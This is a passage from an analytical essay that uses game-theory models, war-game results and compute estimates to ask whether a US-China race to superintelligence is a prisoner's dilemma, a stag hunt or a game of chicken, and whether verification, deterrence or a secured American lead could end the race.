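| Above 9.1% | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

A confident leader may therefore face no dilemma. American officials who think that their country is far ahead and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% would value a mutual race at 2.6 and mutual restraint at 0, so on their own estimates it is false that both countries would be better off holding back. Someone who wanted to change their minds would have to convince them that the lead is smaller or the danger greater. The lead has to be large, though, because a country that puts its chance of winning at 60% is in deadlock only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2%. If both countries believe they are 90% likely to win, neither will want a treaty, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

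Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more detailed model. The model has two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time, from a pause to full speed, while safety advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, both racing and "pacing", in which the companies keep close to what is safe, are stable. If it is high, only pacing is stable.

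In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is ahead can reduce the danger by pausing even while its rival is still catching up, so restraint has some benefit for the leader itself. Neither of the simpler models has an equivalent result. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier.

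### The Manhattan Trap

These thresholds depend on numbers that nobody knows. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to avoid this problem by starting from what advocates of a race already believe. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. The case for racing needs both premises, because coming second would be tolerable if the advantage weren't decisive, and there would be nobody to race against if no rival understood it. They then argue that if both premises are true, the race is extremely dangerous for the countries in it.

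The race could lead to war because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this if China had not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then China would not be racing. It could also avoid it by keeping the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely given the size of the data centres. The remaining possibility is that China expects to win, but that would require a race too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on this argument but cautions that the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict.

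Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat every military on Earth would by definition threaten the country that built it if that country lost control. A decisive advantage also probably requires very fast progress, perhaps because AI systems improve their own successors, since rivals would keep up or intervene if AI improved slowly. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a far more capable one, with little time to develop replacements. A race makes this worse by drawing money and researchers away from safety.

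Katzke and Futerman's point about harm is hard to dispute, but their point about likelihood is weaker than their argument requires. Only the pressure to cut corners comes from the race itself. Fast progress would make control difficult for a joint international project too, so it is a reason for anyone to be wary of building superintelligence.

The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system would have the same decisive advantage at home, so an American victory could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

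The argument applies only to people who hold the strong form of premise 2. An official who merely thinks it is better to be first can reject the argument without contradiction, but also has much less reason to want a Manhattan Project.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate how a government that cares only about survival would reason. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because the risk is lower, even though building endangers everyone else. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned differently about the fear that an atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept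 Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

The example also shows how an agreement could work without appealing to the good of humanity. If a treaty reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 9%, the same government would hold back out of self-interest.

In this example, the United States gains nothing from winning except safety from China. In the LessWrong model, this would make both *W* and the threshold zero, so any risk of catastrophe would turn the race into a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman therefore don't need to estimate the danger. An advocate is most likely to dispute the assumption that winning brings only safety. Someone who wants the United States to have military superiority, or to shape the world after superintelligence, gives *W* a positive value, and for them the race is a stag hunt only if the danger is large enough to outweigh it.

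Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with a payoff matrix. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back whether its rival holds back (10 rather than 0) or races (2 rather than 1). Restraint would therefore be a dominant strategy, and neither country would need to trust the other.

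This contradicts the paper's text, which says that if one country races, the other should race too. The payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone seem to be swapped. If the country that races alone gets 2 and the country that holds back alone gets 0, the game is a stag hunt. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing *p* + 1, where *p* is again the probability that the rival holds back, so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The error does not damage the argument, but the corrected numbers make restraint look very easy.

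Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also end with a stag hunt. In their last step, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation would reduce the risks of advanced AI without making war more likely. Mutual restraint then ranks above racing while the other side holds back, so the result depends on a judgement about how well cooperation would work.

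### How much trust a country needs

A country in a stag hunt still has to decide whether its rival is likely enough to hold back. Compared with racing, holding back loses it the difference between its payoffs from "both race" and "I hold back alone" if the rival races. If the rival also holds back, it gains the difference between "both hold back" and "I race alone". It should hold back only if the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. In RAND's example with *c* = 2, the loss is 1.6 and the gain is 0.4, so the probability must be above 80%. The table applies the same calculation to the other models.

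| Model | Numbers | Rival must be more likely to hold back than |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | *c* = 2 | 80% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | 15% chance of catastrophe, losing worth −10 | 57% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | 15% chance of catastrophe, losing worth −100 | 88% |
| Katzke and Futerman | Corrected matrix | 11% |
| Katzke and Futerman | Corrected matrix, but holding back alone worth −100 | 93% |

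All five rows describe stag hunts. In some of them a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, and in others it should race unless it is nearly certain that its rival will hold back. Fear of a Chinese victory raises how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint before it should hold back itself. In the LessWrong model, making defeat ten times worse raises the required probability from 57% to 88%.

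The last row is a problem for Katzke and Futerman. Their premises imply that being at a rival's mercy is terrible, yet their matrix scores it only one point below a mutual race. They could answer that a mutual race is nearly as terrible. If a mutual race were worth −90 and racing alone −50, the required probability would fall to 14%. Their optimism therefore depends on the claim that a country in a race is hardly any safer than one left behind. Advocates of a national project disagree because they think the United States would probably win.

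### Leaders and the danger they see

All these models treat a country as one player with one set of payoffs, but a few people make the decisions. An essay in Time (2023) points out that the payoffs for a player in the AI race can differ from those for society. Most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot.

Political leaders can differ from their citizens in the same way. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger would harm most Americans but might benefit whoever held the power. If a leader values winning at 50 instead of 10, and catastrophe still costs 100, the threshold in the LessWrong model rises from 9% to 33%. One of the post's readers suggested that a leader might also hope superintelligence would prevent death from old age. The post's author thought this might influence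 the heads of AI companies but probably not governments. But a catastrophe would endanger leaders too, so their interests are closer to their citizens' here than in many wars.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions elections as a limitation of its model of a moratorium. An American president's party competes for the White House every four years, and what helps it win may be bad for the country in the long run.

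Looking only at the short term can even change which game a leader seems to be in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A player earns 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Each round on its own is therefore a deadlock, and a leader who looks only at the next round will see no reason to cooperate. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each on average, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 times their chance of avoiding that loss, so mutual safety is better if the risk is above about 13%.

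Leaders may also think that the danger is small. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the military importance of superintelligence, but a government can be sure that superintelligence would be powerful and still doubt that anyone would lose control of it. Kuiken, who proposed the commission's recommendation, gave that risk little weight. Disagreement between the two countries about this risk would be enough to prevent a deal. If Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and Beijing puts it at 3%, then with the payoffs used above, the United States is in a stag hunt, but China would rather race alone than have both countries hold back. Washington can predict this, so it races too.

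Roussel and colleagues treat the perceived cost of losing control as the most important variable in their model, and they argue it is rising. Between 38% and 51% of the more than 2,700 AI researchers in one survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. That year, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain.

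This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried. It is weaker evidence about governments, because signing a declaration commits them to little, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The heads of the AI companies have gone further. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. If officials adopted the companies' estimates of the danger, many of them would be above the 9% threshold. But officials may not adopt those estimates if they suspect that the companies mainly want protection from new competitors.

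### Cheating in secret

An agreement also requires each country to know what the other is doing. Ash argued that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons in this respect. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if another country uses its own. But if a rival secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the other country may not have time to build one in response.

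Katzke and Futerman reply that verification does not need to be perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would take any chance to cheat, so inspectors would have to catch nearly everything. In a stag hunt, a country cheats only if it thinks the other side is cheating, so inspections only have to give each side enough confidence in the other to keep cooperating. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), their shorter version of the argument for a general audience, adds that the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty each side can tolerate.

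Suppose, for example, that Washington thinks there is a 70% chance that China would keep an agreement, which is below the 80% it needs in RAND's example. Suppose also that inspectors would catch a secret project four times in five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China is keeping the agreement rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92%. This is enough for every row of the table above except the last. If the inspectors would catch only half of secret projects, the chance is 82%, which is still enough in RAND's example but not in the LessWrong model when losing is worth −100. So the reply is sound, provided that the race is a stag hunt for both sides and the inspectors are reasonably good.

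It is less certain whether verification could be good enough. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and they would add outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. They also discuss the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare, which is that inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. The problem is worst for technologies that are already used throughout the economy and the armed forces and whose military and civilian uses look alike.

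Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is such a technology, and that attempts to control all of it would probably fail. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would look unlike ordinary AI development and nobody yet depends on the result. This argument was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The leading companies use the models they sell to help build the next ones, so superintelligence may come from work on ordinary commercial products, and an inspector might not be able to tell the two apart. Katzke and Futerman also concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. A government might also hide a data centre in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

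The timing of discovery matters as much as its likelihood. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each company keep its new capabilities hidden for a fixed period. A longer period lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Inspectors would have to find a secret project while the rival country could still catch up, and faster AI research would give them less time to do so.

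## Is the race a game of chicken?

The race is a game of chicken only if each country would rather lose than have both countries race. Some advocates of a national project hope that China will come to have this preference, see that the United States is not going to stop, and settle for the best terms it can get.

The models in Abraham et al. and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rule out a game of chicken through the questionable assumption that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do.

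### When losing is better than a shared race

This example keeps the LessWrong payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −100 for catastrophe, but assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one country races and 20% if both do. As before, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, and holding back while the other races is worth −14.5. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the payoffs for winning and losing cancel out, and the 20% chance of catastrophe makes the average −20.

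| Outcome for one country | Risk of 5% however many race | Risk of 5% if one races, 20% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| I race alone | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| I hold back alone | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |

The RAND model changes in the same way. In the earlier example, where AGI was worth 10 to the first country and 2 to the second, the game becomes chicken if the loss from racing is 1 when one country is reckless and 3 when both are.

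In chicken, a country does best by racing if its rival holds back, so confidence that the rival will hold back gives it more reason to race, whereas in a stag hunt enough confidence would lead it to hold back too. With the payoffs for chicken in the right-hand column, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than 55% likely to hold back. Inspections that only reassured each side that the other was holding back would therefore tempt both to cheat, so a treaty would also need penalties.

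A second project does not by itself raise the risk enough to make the race a game of chicken. If each of two projects has an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined chance is 9.75%, and the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes chicken when the combined chance reaches 14.5%. To reach that level, rivalry has to make each project a little more dangerous than it would have been alone. If each project's risk rises from 5% to 8%, the combined risk is about 15%.

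There is some evidence that rivalry makes AI companies less cautious. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, collects it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing explains part of the change, but he doubts that it explains all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults that they knew about or could easily have found.

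How bad it is to lose matters at least as much as how far the risk rises. The next table keeps the risk at 5% for a country that races alone and changes only the value of losing.

| Value of losing | The race is chicken if the risk when both race is above |
|---|---|
| −2 | 10.5% |
| −10 | 14.5% |
| −50 | 41% |
| −100 (as bad as catastrophe) | Never |

The race cannot be a game of chicken for an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction, however dangerous the race becomes. For someone who expects life under a Chinese lead to be tolerable, it becomes one at a fairly low level of danger. The same reasoning applies to China, so an American plan that relies on China yielding can work only if China's leaders think defeat would be bearable.

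### Getting the other driver to swerve

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who wins at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that the car can no longer turn, and swerves. The trick fails if the other driver isn't looking, or has just done the same thing.

Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States gets clearly ahead and then offers China terms, partly follows this logic, though he does not call it chicken and relies more on the size of the lead than on irreversible commitments. A lead does help. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning a mutual race, and two projects bring a combined risk of 9.75%. A mutual race is then worth about −17 to China, which is worse than the −14.5 it gets by yielding. It is worth about −2.5 to the United States, which is much better than holding back alone. China is therefore in a game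 of chicken, while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. The American threat to keep racing is credible without a binding commitment, as long as China believes the American estimate of who is ahead.

If the lead is smaller, the United States has to convince China that it will keep racing even when stopping would be wiser. Spending money alone does not convince China, since a government that paused could rent its data centres to ordinary customers. The multiyear contracts that the US-China commission recommended would make cancellation more expensive, but a new president or Congress could still decide to stop.

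The commitment also works only if China can see it. Satellites can show a project's size but not how close it is to superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner wants to keep that progress secret. He wants a two-year lead so that there is time for a pause, but a country that had irreversibly committed itself to racing could not pause. If the United States kept the option to pause, it could commit itself at most to finishing first, and China could still hope to catch up during the pause.

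The United States could make yielding more attractive by offering China better terms. If losing on those terms were worth −2 to China instead of −10, yielding would be worth −6.9. China would then do better to yield than to race at a combined risk of 9.75%, even with equal odds of winning. But this assumes that the United States would keep its promise once it had the power to break it. On these numbers, China should yield only if it thinks the United States is at least 63% likely to do so.

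If both countries commit, both get the worst outcome, which is −20 in the first example. Because the advantage goes to whichever country commits first, each has a reason to commit early, before anyone knows how dangerous the systems will be.

Governments seldom bind themselves so completely. More often they practise brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of a disaster neither wants until one gives way. The political scientist James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war even if it cared less about the outcome. In a nuclear crisis, how much each side cares counts at least as much as its strength. The United States, for example, has not been able to force North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has a tiny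 economy.

Fearon is writing about nuclear risk, but a government could also bid in an AI race by cutting tests or letting AI systems run more of the research. The auction would then favour whichever government worried less about loss of control, even if that government had misjudged the risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that officials who fear defeat might accept a risk of 10% or more. They report that Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk for the first atomic test at three in a million.

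### Attack as a third move

A country that is losing the race can attack the leader's project instead of racing or yielding. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose authors are the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's project threatens a state whether or not the rival can control the superintelligence it builds, because a rival that kept control could dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone. States will therefore sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country a monopoly of power, and since each knows that the others will do so, none will dare to seek that monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction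 of the Cold War.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks. The lowest rung is espionage. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. It also argues that defence is impractical, because no one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

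Their objection to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence follows from this. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of requisitioned chips and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. Satellites would find it easily. China would not wait to receive American orders or to find out whether the Americans could control what they had built. They expect that such a project would usually lead to extreme escalation.

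Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this project to the US-China commission, which asked only for long contracts with existing companies and priority orders for supplies. The compound they describe looks much more like Aschenbrenner's plan. Their objection therefore applies to a merged, secret project that openly seeks dominance, but only weakly to a programme of federal contracts.

In the running example, China gets −14.5 if the United States races alone. Suppose that sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project and returning both countries to 0. An attack is then worth 7.25 to China, which gains by attacking if the harm from retaliation and other consequences is less than that. The United States can expect only 2.25 from racing instead of 4.5, and it would prefer mutual restraint if the attack and its aftermath did it more than 2.25 of further harm. If China thinks that losing is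 as bad as catastrophe, the attack is worth up to 50 to it. Telling China that superintelligence will bring total dominance therefore gives it a stronger reason to attack.

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), doubt that the threat is real. Their review of the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war, in what the researchers call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on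 the Path to Superintelligence*.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on both sides being ready to strike first. The post *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that starting a nuclear war wins nothing, while superintelligence offers an enormous prize. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10, racing alone would still be worth 45 with an even chance of sabotage, and deterring it would take much heavier damage.

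The objection about targets is strong when applied to today's industry, whose data centres and chips are spread over many sites, but weaker for a national project that gathers the best researchers and machines in one place. Advocates want centralisation partly to keep spies out, but it would also mean that an attacker would need to hit fewer sites.

The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the RAND argument. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. But someone sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, which was far cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid.

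Sabotage seems most likely at the end of the ladder where attackers have least to lose. Karl Mueller, one of the three critics, points out in Kreps and colleagues' volume that defences deter an attacker only if attacking has a downside. If it has almost none, even a tiny chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. Hidden attacks are also hard to punish, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Covert sabotage may therefore be impossible to deter, whereas a threat of missile strikes may not be believed because carrying it out would hurt the attacker too much.

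The mutual sabotage in Root's models fits this pattern. It is the dominant equilibrium even in the simplest version, which is played once, although both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. In MAIM, by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep projects in check. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. It is surprising that repeated play does so, since Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can sustain restraint while AGI is still distant. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to more actors, and systems that do not do what people intend.

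Mazarr would rather make attacks pointless. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country total power. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up technically, improves its intelligence and makes its infrastructure harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. Both proposals would suit the United States if it could safely come second for a while. If one breakthrough could be decisive, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep.

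### The war games

Game-theory models don't show what people would do under pressure. The best evidence on that is in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between AI projects. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing that turn, and may keep their actions secret. They also have budgets, and scores for soft, military and cyber power. A facilitator decides what happens, and near the end a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

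In "quite a few" of the games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, usually late, when it became clear that the leader was about to deploy the most advanced AI. One typical attack was a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's research. Some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. War never improved the ending, partly because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to rush.

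The losing side often felt justified in attacking because the winner had not agreed beforehand to leave it alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that if one system was going to dominate, a guarantee of each country's autonomy was critical. Aschenbrenner would offer China something similar, but only after an American victory was clear, which is often when the losing side attacked in the games. An earlier offer would require trust, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues see no easy way to stop a winner from breaking its word. They think it would take unprecedented cooperation on each side's most sensitive technology.

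Other forms of restraint also did badly. Governments often tried to negotiate near the end of a race, and usually failed. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. When a team was ready to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitators almost always offered it a chance to delay for safety, but no team accepted. Games in which players had paused earlier tended to end better.

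This is weak evidence about real governments. The three people who ran the sessions also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They worked largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't report how many games ended in an attack. Most players were American or European, and many already worked on AI or were training to. Players also faced no real consequences for losing a war. Still, the results show that people who know the subject often found attack more natural than surrender when playing a losing government. Anyone proposing a plan that counts on China to yield has to explain why China's leaders would behave differently.

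### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 volume that speed could make the race less dangerous. She thinks states blunder into crises because they are unsure what their rivals can do and what their rivals will tolerate. She compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is even harder to judge than missiles, because it lies in code and data that nobody can count from above. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to make a mistake.

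AGI could then help end the uncertainty. Kreps imagines governments using it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Their systems could follow shared rules for testing such forecasts, so two governments would at least agree on a move's likely consequences.

She argues for a fast race conducted in the open. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, and suggests that they could also track chips and energy use. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides is at a disadvantage. This is a serious problem for her argument, because a race gives both sides more to hide. A secret national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants would be fast but not open.

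Clear information could also make an attack more likely. In the war games, the side that was behind attacked when it learned it was about to lose. Uncertainty may have protected the leader until then. Kreps's timetable is also outdated. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so hurrying would shorten a long and dangerous wait. If AGI is only a few years away, hurrying removes much less of the uncertainty and takes time from safety work.

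Several of the other contributors' arguments bear on Kreps's, though none of them answers her by name. Brundage considers speed a danger in its own right. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and habits of consultation, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks. He fears a first strike by a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail, and a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people understand what is happening.

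Fearon thinks such a state would probably be mistaken. He doubts that AGI could find and destroy every weapon of a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the target could add decoys or new ways to deliver its bombs. A country that came second would still have its deterrent, so it would have little reason to attack or to race whatever the risks. If Fearon is right, Kreps's uncertain period is less dangerous than she fears, and countries have less need to rush through it.

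Leaders may not believe this, and Mueller argues that their decisions will depend on what they think AGI can do, even if they are wrong. A government could attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. It could also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy what it needed, and try to put the technology to better use. He sets out three ways to prevent an attack by leaders who do feel threatened: protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance, such as openness or shared technology. An American government that announced a race for dominance could still use the first two, but its reassurances would be much harder to believe.

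## Would a secured US lead end the race?

A country can be ahead without being able to stop its rival. For an American lead to end the race, it would have to give the United States enough power to make China give up. That requires at least five things:

1. AI becomes much more capable very suddenly, so that a lead of a few months turns into a huge difference in power.
2. China does not steal the American system or the methods behind it.
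3. China does not soon reach the same level by copying or through its own research.
4. The United States finds a way round China's nuclear deterrent.
5. The American government is willing to use its advantage, or at least to make a threat that China believes.

If each of these were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 33%. They are linked, because an AI system that could defeat a nuclear deterrent could probably also guard its owner's secrets, but being fairly confident of each one is still not enough to be confident of all five.

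RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants' beliefs about the advantage of coming first influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. The participants wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether such an advantage would last.

### How a few months could become decisive

The advocates' best argument is that AI will soon do AI research. Even some opponents of the race accept this. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AGI, but he expects runaway progress once AI systems match people at AI research.

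Suppose automated researchers work ten times as fast as human ones, and the United States gets them six months before China. In those six months, the United States would do research that would take human researchers five years. Its lead would grow further if each generation of AI sped up the development of the next. Today's gap would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the later one.

In Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, the winning side was at least 20 years ahead. If automated researchers made a decade's progress in a year, as he expects, a country would need a two-year lead to get that far ahead, which is about the lead he wants. With a six-month lead, research would have to speed up 40-fold to produce the same gap.

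The head start is also temporary. Once China has automated researchers, its research speeds up too, and it is again six months behind. The United States would have those six months to design new weapons, build them in large numbers and train its forces to use them, and any pause for safety would shorten that time.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in capability would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, dominance depends on the size of the gap between countries, and a large gap is hard to open up if each advance takes more resources than the last while followers can learn from the leader. They accept that AI systems that invent better algorithms might escape these diminishing returns, and consider this one of the main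 uncertainties.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect very fast progress to make loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. Aguirre likewise expects AGI to absorb power rather than grant it. This shows that the United States might not win even with a runaway lead, but not that China could keep up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts by changing a payoff in the advocates' prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so racing is no longer a dominant strategy. But the size of the reduction is a judgement, and an advocate who lowered the value only to 3.5 would still have a prisoner's dilemma.

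So far, AI has improved quickly but without a jump of this kind. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. Reasoning more than doubled the pace, but DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model of its own only four months after OpenAI. Advocates can reply that they expect the jump only when AI does most AI research by itself, and a steady trend before that point does not rule it out.

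### The gap in late 2026

American companies made every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months, so the American lead was always well short of two years. It seems to have narrowed since. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

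The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Satellite images suggest that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

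Chips are the main reason. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Advanced AI chips also need special fast memory, which export controls make hard for Huawei to get. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Nvidia's chips would by then get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's.

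China is only months behind the United States despite having much less computing power, in part because Chinese companies use their chips efficiently and learn from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China achieves with its own chips, data and researchers from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which requires only a customer's access to that other model.

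Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap was 8 points on the index. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the leading models may have been improving faster. If progress keeps speeding up, a four-month lead will mean a larger difference in capability each year, as the advocates' argument predicts.

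Outright theft would shorten the lead further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, observers generally put the AI companies at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A government project might or might not do better. Stolen weights are of limited use without chips to run them. If China stole an automated researcher but had a tenth of America's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. For now, China's shortage of chips may protect an American lead better than secrecy does.

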